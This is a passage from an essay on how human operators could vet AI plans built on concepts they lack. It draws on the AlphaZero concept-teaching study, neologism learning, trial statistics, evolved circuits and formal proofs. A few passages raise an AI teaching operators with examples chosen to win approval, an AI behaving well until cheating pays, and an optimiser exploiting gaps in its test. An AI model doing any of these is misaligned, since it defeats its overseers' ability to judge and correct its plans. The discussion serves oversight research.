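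*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person who makes mistakes can safely accept a claim by checking small parts of it. Suppose that, even with the person's mistakes, each check catches a false claim at least half the time, however cleverly the AI answers. A false claim then has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks. If the person also carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time, and the AI always answers adequately, a true claim passes all five about 90 percent of the time. More checks would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Small checks can work where one big check would be too tiring to do reliably, but Zhang and colleagues have tested the approach only in simulations where a second AI plays the person.

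The guarantee requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and a known chance that each check will expose a false one. In their example, a conference organiser checks an AI's schedule for conflicts by comparing randomly chosen entries with a fixed list of speaker and room requirements. An operator could check a farming plan against a list of requirements in the same way, but someone who had never heard of the machines would not have put them on the list.

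## Teaching people the concepts an AI uses

An operator who knew what the machines in the farming plan were could add them to the list of things to check. Teaching operators the missing concepts might therefore be better than looking for ways to manage without them. A visiting engineer could teach a tenth-century builder about air conditioning, but no human teacher knows a concept that an AI has formed by itself. Somebody first has to find the concept inside the AI and turn it into a lesson.

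Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They then tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players.

### Extracting a concept

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program that uses the network to look many moves ahead. In any position, the search selects one line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) over others. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains this choice and that the network represents the concept as a direction. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

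Write v for the direction, z⁺ₜ for the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for the activation after t moves of a rejected line. The preferred line should score at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

If the preferred line works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Of all the directions that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size. This sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. As stated, the conditions would also allow a direction with every weight at zero, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.

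Suppose an activation had only three numbers. After one move, it is (4, 1, 7) on the preferred line and (4, 3, 2) on the rejected one. The directions (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0) both score the preferred line higher, with 7 against 2 and −1 against −3, so either could be the concept. After the second move, the activations are (5, 6, 8) and (5, 2, 3). The first direction still scores the preferred line higher, with 8 against 3, but the second scores it lower, with −6 against −2. More comparisons leave fewer candidates, so Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred one.

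The researchers looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that the program learned late in its training. To decide where in the network to look, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions covered by each set of activations. In layer 19 the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of about 5 percent. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions may represent something that human play lacks.

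In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. In layer 19, the conditions held on 99 percent of new examples for the presence of a particular piece, 92 percent for a set of strategic themes, and 76 percent for concepts from another chess program, Stockfish. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a strategic theme could also make it better at puzzles on that theme, so the network probably uses these directions.

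AlphaZero also has many ordinary chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could detect many of them in its network, although it wasn't trained to think like a person. This overlap gave the later study a big advantage, because a new concept was likely to be related to ones the players already knew.

### Two filters

The search for directions produces many candidates, and a lot of them represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a candidate only if another network could learn from it. This pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but seldom chose the finished program's move in positions that called for the concept, which they call prototypes. The researchers trained the pupil to imitate AlphaZero's choices on some prototypes, then measured how often it agreed with AlphaZero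 on prototypes it had not seen.

Pupils that studied prototypes improved much more than pupils that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the main directions in human games:

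novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, for instance, the novelty score would be 0.08. They kept a concept only if its score stayed above zero no matter how many directions they used for the rebuilding. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. About 17 or 18 in every thousand candidates passed all the filters.

The novelty score compares the kinds of positions that arise in human games and in AlphaZero's games, because both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster could understand an idea well and hardly ever get the chance to use it, so the score doesn't directly measure what people know. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any new idea is related to a general one players already have, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

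### Four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two players had the same set.

In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. They got no explanation and no name for the concept, and did not know which puzzles shared a concept. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

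| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published gain for player 4 is 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

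Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. With those results, an ordinary standard error across the thirteen concepts would be at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

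A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Some networks studied random positions instead of prototypes, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines on unrelated puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious. The scores could also understate what the players learned. According to the 2023 version, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. The study is best read as a proof of concept, which is how Schut and colleagues present it.

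### A concept its discoverers could not quite describe

Schut and colleagues describe one of the concepts as using short-term tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by moving one's own pieces to better squares. In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3.

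The detour looks pointless because the bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved in the meantime, which exposes Black's king a little. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White then continues developing the other pieces and stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved.

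A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn from in front of its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn push "not natural". They solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their description may not capture the whole concept, and that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. So a player got better at using a concept that nobody could fully state. People learn many skills this way, but an operator who had to justify approving a plan would find that hard if the best reason available was a feeling for which plans look right.

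Another concept involved gaining space on the board while having fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. One player found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle on this concept but missed its move in a later one. The 2023 paper concludes that the player had not learned the concept, and suggests that teaching such a concept may take more examples.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles, so they didn't have to name the concepts. But an operator who wants to discuss a plan with an AI needs a way to refer to the concepts the plan depends on. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words (neologisms) for concepts that people or machines have no word for.

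A language without the word "house" could still describe houses, but conversations about them would be tedious, and nobody could form words like "houseboat". A useful word covers enough cases to be worth remembering, but not so many that the listener learns nothing from it. Chess players already use such words with each other, such as "fork" and "pin".

A new word can also stop people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. OpenAI researchers found a single number in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a label such as "machine sentiment", as a reminder that the machine's category probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

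Critics could reply that existing words are enough if people use a lot of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but answer that the descriptions would be long and hard to combine with other ideas. That is a good reason to add new words for convenience. But if long descriptions are enough, a missing word is seldom the operator's main problem, because someone who knows what a compressor does can manage without the word "compressor".

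### Training a word into a model

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word with its own embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word into prompts, and pair each prompt with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding, E_w, to reduce the average loss:

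minimise over E_w: E[L(x, y_c, y_r)]

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. The loss L falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to both the rejected response and its own initial probability. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. The model was a small version of Google's Gemma, and the training data came from 700 instructions. With "ensure", Gemma's responses to the test instructions never met either length requirement. With the new word, they did so much more often. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words, ordinary Gemma stopped 344 words short, while the version with the new word wrote enough. Gemma had learned only about length from the new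 word, though, and the longer recipe lists crumbled ladyfingers, the biscuits in tiramisu, but never uses them.

The second experiment tested variety by having a model guess a secret number from 1 to 9 in repeated tries. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69 percent of the time, and within 40 tries more than 99 percent of the time. Ordinary Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so its chance of success after 100 tries is about 20 percent. A word trained to mean "give a different answer from before" made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

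Both of these words teach the model a human concept. An operator usually needs to learn the model's concepts instead, and the third experiment attempts this. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. A new word was then trained on the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses, so that it would stand for what Gemma rates as good. When asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively and gave the results an average rating of 3.8. When asked for the opposite, it tended to refuse, and the average was 3.2. The gap is small, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4, but people did learn that it rates rich language higher and refusals lower.

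### A word that works without being understood

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers, using 2,100 examples for each. On average, a new word closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the examples. The word for long answers did worst, closing only 36 percent. Words for more complex concepts, such as talking about everything in terms of islands, also did well in four cases out of five.

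They then asked the model to define its new words, and it often could, although it had never been given a definition. It described the word for wrong answers as producing incomplete or meaningless replies, "like a digital shrug". To check these descriptions, the team replaced each new word in a prompt with its description and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. The descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average.

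The average hides a case where the model's description of a new word mostly failed. The word itself made the model use "like" far more often, closing 103 percent of the gap, but the description closed only 32 percent. So a model can respond reliably to a concept that it cannot describe well enough to reproduce the effect. This concept is simple enough that anyone shown a few examples would spot it. With a concept people lacked, they might have only the bad description.

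When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". This makes little sense in English, but when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the replies of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" passes their test because the test measures whether a description works on the machine, not whether a person learns anything from reading it.

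Having a word for a concept is therefore different from understanding it, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also note. A tenth-century builder could learn the word "compressor" in a minute and use it correctly to order a new one, without knowing what a compressor does. This may be a little dangerous, because an operator who has used a new word in fifty conversations with an AI, and got sensible replies each time, might easily come to feel that they know what it means even if they don't.

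### Predicting the machine's answer

Schut and colleagues tested understanding more strictly, by asking the players to find AlphaZero's move in new puzzles. An operator could take a similar test by predicting how a machine will classify new cases, which would show whether they can apply the concept without being told the answer. The test also works for a concept that no one can put into words, like the one in the chess puzzles.

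For testing whether someone has learned a new concept, a few cases where it disagrees with its nearest familiar substitute are more useful than a long test made up of typical cases. Suppose an AI sorts 100 fields into two groups using a concept the operator is trying to learn, and on 90 of them its answer matches whether the soil is damp. An operator who has learned nothing and treats the new word as another name for "damp" will predict the AI's answer correctly on those 90 fields and incorrectly on the other ten. Someone guessing at random would get nine or more of those ten right only about 1 percent of the time, so a score that high is unlikely to be luck.

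Passing a test of predicting the AI's judgments shows that a person shares its concept, but that concept may be a poor guide to what is safe. In 1930, a student who could perfectly predict which gases an expert would call safe refrigerants would have included CFCs, which were later found to damage the ozone layer. For vetting, it would be better to ask people what a plan will do, such as what will happen to the crops if half the machines fail, and to compare their answers with a simulation or a small trial as well as with the AI's forecast.

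To reach this level, people may need a good teacher. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model tutor that tracks what a student knows and chooses the next step accordingly. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could then introduce a new concept, which Kim and colleagues call "super_chess_37", through puzzles chosen for that player, and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters in the chess study had no such tutor. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

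Nobody has yet tested such a tutor on concepts that people lack. Kim and colleagues expect the tutor to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation is different and students vary in background and learning preferences. It would be harder still to check whether the tutor had taught a superhuman concept correctly. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the conversations help people with a real task, such as debugging a model faster.

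### Passing a concept on, and in what order

Operators retire and change jobs, so a concept has to spread from person to person to be of lasting use. Brinkmann and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, describes an experiment in which later players of a game learned from earlier ones. The researchers found that people could understand, pass on and preserve a strategy discovered by a machine if they were unlikely to find it themselves, if they could learn it, and if it had a clear advantage.

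Go players have kept and spread what they learned from machines since 2016, which fits this result. The third condition is a worry for operators, because a player who adopts a better strategy soon sees a better score, while an operator who refuses a bad plan after understanding its side effect sees nothing happen. Knowledge that only prevents accidents may be harder to preserve, as it is in other safety work.

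The order of lessons may also matter. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in AI agents. The game has a board with nine pieces of various shapes and colours and a bucket at each corner. A hidden rule determines which piece may go into which bucket and when, and the player can discover it only by making moves that the game accepts or rejects.

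Mathew and colleagues trained agents on one or two rules, then compared how many moves they needed to learn another rule with how many they needed from scratch. One rule combined taking pieces in reading order with putting them in nearby buckets. Agents that had already learned the two parts separately needed about a fifth as many moves as they did from scratch. For another combined rule, some agents that had first learned unrelated rules needed more than three times as many moves as they did from scratch.

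These effects depended on how the agent represented the board. Agents that received each piece as a single object, with its colour, shape and position together, showed the strong effects in both directions. Agents that received separate maps of colours and shapes gained little from learning the parts of the reading-order rule first. If people are at all similar, a concept will be much easier to teach to someone whose existing concepts divide the world in a compatible way, and experience in the wrong field could be a handicap. This is speculation, because the study measured transfer between rules within an agent, not from an AI to a person. The report also describes its results as exploratory.

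In the part of the study that involved people, Mathew and colleagues tried to tell from a player's record of right and wrong moves whether a simulated bot had been helping. Their best result was 93.5 percent accuracy, but 28 of the 31 records in that test came from players with help, so answering "helped" every time would have scored 90 percent. An operator would want to know whether the players could still apply a rule after the help stopped, but the study did not test this.

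### Concepts that fail the filter

The chess study's first filter discards concepts that a pupil cannot learn, which are the ones that would give an operator the most trouble. The filter suited Schut and colleagues, who wanted to find knowledge useful to people and could choose which concepts to teach. An operator has to deal with whatever concepts the plan depends on, and if such a filter would have removed one of them, teaching the others successfully does not help.

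The figure of 97.6 percent doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can't learn, because many of the discarded directions were probably of no use to anyone and the pupil was a network rather than a person. The results for the thirteen concepts shown to grandmasters are more relevant. All thirteen had passed both filters and the grandmasters were among the best players alive, but they did not improve on five of the concepts. The method also considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction and looked for one concept per line of play, whereas a plan may depend on several at once.

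The filter might be more useful to an operator as a warning. If engineers could identify the directions behind a plan, they could try to teach each one to a weaker model. If a direction clearly affected the plan but no weaker model could learn it, the operator would have a good reason to delay approval. Directions that a weaker model could learn would still need testing on people.

### What chess makes easy

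Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to tell who is right in chess than in science or medicine. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so agreement with it is a good measure of progress, and the rules determine who wins. A plan for a region's farms has no such measure, so an operator taught by an AI could increasingly agree with the AI while both were wrong about the soil.

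The prediction test partly answers this objection because it needs only the machine's classifications, not the truth about the world. Those classifications are enough to show whether the lesson worked, but to find out whether the concept deserves trust, people still have to compare its predictions with what happens. Teaching makes this easier, since an operator who understands what the machines are supposed to do can think of experiments that might prove the AI wrong.

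AlphaZero was also a convenient teacher because its lines came from a search for good moves, not from an attempt to get anything approved. An AI that both proposes a plan and teaches the operator how to judge it might choose examples that make the plan look good, particularly if its training rewarded approval. Kim and colleagues concede that their kind of tutoring may be unsuitable for high-stakes cases where a model might be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal activity, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false explanation consistent with what the researchers observe. A simpler precaution would be to have a different AI do the teaching, although that AI would need to have the same concept.

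### Whether there is time to learn

The grandmasters studied only 12 to 16 puzzles each, and afterwards still missed more than half of the new ones. Schut and colleagues think the grandmasters might have learned much more without a time limit. That is plausible, but an operator who must decide within hours also has a time limit, and very few operators will know their field as well as a world champion knows chess.

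Learning a concept is more worthwhile if it comes up again. A forty-hour lesson would be far too long for one plan, but if the concept appeared in two hundred plans, the lesson would average twelve minutes per plan. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect successful new words to be reusable in this way. Operators could also specialise, as doctors do, so that each had to learn only the concepts of one field.

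This doesn't help with the first plan to use a new concept, which may be the one where an operator most needs to understand it. There may also be too few examples to teach from, since the chess method relied on finding many positions that called for the same idea. The operator could ask the AI to make up similar cases, but would then have to trust it to choose them fairly.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues argued that people should start learning from AI systems while most of these systems are still cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman. Models have become far more capable since then, so some of that time has already passed. The case for starting early is still fairly good, because each concept people learn helps them learn others. But starting early requires someone to decide which concepts to teach before anyone has seen the plans that will depend on them.

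## Accepting a plan on tests or proofs without understanding how it works

An operator with no time to learn a plan's concepts might approve it because it has worked in tests. Doctors have long accepted treatments on this basis. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts calmed patients with mania. He came to lithium while testing his mistaken suspicion that a toxin in the patients' urine caused mania, and he first used it only to help dissolve uric acid for injection into guinea pigs. The animals became lethargic, so he tried lithium on people. Controlled trials followed, and in 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for mania. Its label still lists the mechanism as unknown.

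US law requires adequate safety tests of a new drug and "substantial evidence", from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that it works. The law does not require anyone to know how the drug works. If nobody knows the mechanism, FDA rules require the manufacturer to state this on the label.

Doctors also manage lithium's dangers without knowing how the drug works. An effective dose is close to a poisonous one, so they measure the concentration in the patient's blood. They also check the kidneys and thyroid, which long-term treatment can damage. But they know to check these organs largely because lithium harmed earlier patients.

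A trial can be a better guide than a good explanation. In the 1980s many doctors gave encainide or flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death, and these drugs suppressed them, so it made sense that the drugs would save lives. An operator who insisted on understanding a treatment before approving it would have been satisfied with this explanation. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

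### What three thousand safe cases establish

How much a trial can establish about safety depends on its size. Let p be the chance that a treatment seriously harms any one patient. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

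p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a trial of 3,000 patients finds no serious harm, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is about 0.1 percent. The true rate may be zero, but the trial is also compatible with serious harm to 1,000 out of every million people who take the drug.

Regulators use the same reasoning. E1, an international guideline from the 1990s, generally accepts 100 patients treated for a year as the minimum for a drug meant for long-term use. It notes that if none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3 percent, which is the rule of three with n = 100.

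The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble later ones. Suppose an AI's tiny machines go into 3,000 fields in one valley during one dry summer, and nothing goes wrong. If the machines damage crops only in wet weather, the dry summer would have kept all 3,000 fields safe, so together they count as a single case for that danger. The trial would also miss any harm that appears only after it ends.

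A plan that people can carry out only once has no bound of this kind beforehand, because n is zero and every value of p from 0 to 1 fits the evidence. If the plan succeeded, the exact formula with n = 1 would give an upper limit of 95 percent on p, but the operator would already have made the decision.

The operator could instead estimate the risk from the AI's earlier plans. If there had been 3,000 and none had caused a disaster, the rule of three would put the disaster rate below 0.1 percent for plans drawn from the same mix. But a plan that relies on a new mechanism is not a random draw from that mix, and a dishonest AI could behave well until it had a plan worth cheating on.

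It is often better to try the plan on a small scale first, so that it can fail more than once without doing much harm. This works only for effects that don't depend on scale. A trial at one junction would not reveal a traffic jam caused by forty thousand instructions acting together, and the CFCs in a few hundred refrigerators would have done no measurable damage to the ozone layer.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

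An AI's plan is more like a machine with many parts than like a drug, which is usually one molecule. Since the 1990s, engineers have used automated search to design machines that they then had trouble explaining. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early case from the University of Sussex, in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit on a real chip. The chip was made of small cells, and a computer could set each cell to perform a simple logical operation and connect to its neighbours.

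The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It could use 100 cells but no clock or other timing device. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tone lasted about 100,000 times as long.

The algorithm began with fifty random designs. It loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the difference in its average output. It carried the best design into the next generation and made the rest by combining and slightly altering designs, with better ones more likely to be parents. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

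To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values and watched for any change in performance. Only 32 were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

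During evolution, the chip's temperature had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent, and restoring perfect performance there took another 100 generations of evolution.

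Thompson's proposed remedy was to test every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Choosing these tests required only the general knowledge that heat and manufacturing differences affect electronics, not an understanding of the circuit. Operators can often test a plan they don't understand in a similar way, by varying the conditions they know tend to matter. The plan could still fail if a condition that nobody thought to vary, and that stayed the same in every test, later changes.

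### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Engineers usually start with a familiar layout and adjust its dimensions, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains. Sengupta's group starts with the electrical behaviour it wants, such as how much of a signal entering at one terminal should come out at another. A program then searches for a pattern of metal that behaves this way. A neural network trained on simulated patterns estimates each candidate's behaviour much faster than a full simulation could.

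Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises Sengupta's own account of the results. One amplifier's layout looked more like a QR code than the regular, symmetrical structures engineers are used to, but the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* (2025) also reports measurements on chips the group had manufactured, so the evidence does not come only from simulation.

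These chips are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit. Engineers know the equations for electric and magnetic fields around metal, and a simulator can apply them to any pattern. But engineers lack a shorter explanation, in terms of familiar parts with separate jobs, that would let them predict the effect of a change without rerunning the simulator. For an amplifier this may not matter much, because bandwidth, power and efficiency are most of what a buyer wants to know, and the buyer can test for overheating or interference separately.

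Later work suggests such explanations may become harder to find as the designs improve. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a search that needs no training examples and uses several of a chip's metal layers, while the Princeton work used one. The extra layers help make the chips smaller and better, but they give an engineer more to explain, and the layouts are close to uninterpretable.

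### Detectors tested in simulation

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by using laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; final version published in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for better designs than Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO.

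They began with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings. Some settings turn a part off or make it transparent, so one grid can represent a great many detectors. A program called Urania adjusted the settings to make the simulated detector as sensitive as possible, using about 1.5 million processor-hours. It found 50 designs that beat Voyager, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for each kind of signal. For signals from the aftermath of a collision between neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that can pick up events 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should pick up about 69 times as many.

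The search also exploited gaps in the test. When the simulator checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies. Krenn and colleagues dealt with this by checking 100 frequencies. They also found that some designs had unacceptable noise from heat in the mirrors' coatings, which the main search had not included. They reran the optimisation with longer minimum distances between mirrors. This reduced the noise, though some designs would still need better coatings to reach their full potential. The physicists could find both problems because they already knew what to look for.

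The paper explains three designs in detail. One has an extra three-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the point where the light is measured. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that he would have called the design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. It took months to work out that the ring was probably reducing quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had described decades earlier and nobody had tried. So the concept needed to understand the design was already in the literature.

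In at least one case, the researchers gave up performance for understanding, accepting half the sensitivity to get a simpler version of the neutron-star design. Many of the tricks in the other designs are still "completely alien" to them, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

A simulated detector could still fail when somebody builds it, but an earlier design from Krenn's group has passed that test. Their software proposed a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never met, so that measurements on one are correlated with measurements on the other. Krenn was convinced that the design was wrong, but the group confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it worked in the laboratory. A failure would have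 wasted some time and equipment, and these limited stakes are a large part of why physicists can risk building things that they first take for mistakes.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, but a proof can cover every case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean.

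One form of the conjecture is about long lists of equations, each linking two unknown positions on a clock face, such as "x is three hours ahead of y". In some lists, at least 99 percent of the equations can be true together, while in others no more than 1 percent can. The conjecture implies that telling these two kinds of list apart is "NP-hard" if the clock has enough hours. No fast method could then do it reliably unless P equals NP, which hardly any expert believes. The same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

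Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. An expert might need months to absorb it, but people can know that the theorem is true before then. In Lean, every definition and step is written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A persuasive but mistaken passage has no effect on the kernel, though it might fool the trained verifier in a prover-verifier game.

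People still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, and they have to read the theorem, including its definitions. Reading the theorem is usually far less work than reading the proof. For an operator, the main attraction of formal proof is that the theorem can be stated in concepts they understand, even if the proof uses concepts they lack.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), a declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. An operator deciding whether to approve a plan may need only a proof that it is safe, provided the proof covers everything the operator cares about. But an operator who doesn't understand the proof can't easily tell what would happen if one of its assumptions were slightly wrong,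 and real-world conditions often differ slightly from the ones people assumed.

A proof about a plan relies on a model of the world, which may leave out something that matters. From the wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit, an engineer could have proved that cells with no path to the output had no effect on it and could be switched off. The proof would have been valid for the diagram, but some of those cells did affect the output on the actual chip. Computer security has a real example in Spectre, a group of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018. These attacks recover secrets from traces left by work that a processor begins and then abandons. A program proved never to output a password could still leak it this way, because the usual mathematical models of a processor did not include those traces.

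Even when the model is accurate, a proof establishes only the statement proved. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

This omission is easy to fix because everyone knows what sorting is, but it is harder to write down everything people want from a tidy house. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter, which might hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. For AI used in science, they recommend carefully limited objectives and rigorous verification, so that researchers can benefit from surprising results without trusting them blindly. This advice is sensible, but verification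 depends on how well someone has described what to verify.

### Effects that are not on the list

Tests, like proofs, depend on a list of requirements. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, one of the chemists who developed CFCs as refrigerants, demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. The test correctly showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, the two dangers everyone had in mind, but the list of requirements did not include avoiding damage to the ozone layer.

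Operators who lack a concept are worse off than Midgley's audience, who lacked only a fact. They could test the machines in the farming plan for their effect on yield, water and soil acidity. But if the machines also changed a soil property that people had no word for and no instrument to detect, nobody could include it in the test protocol or in the statement a theorem prover is given to prove.

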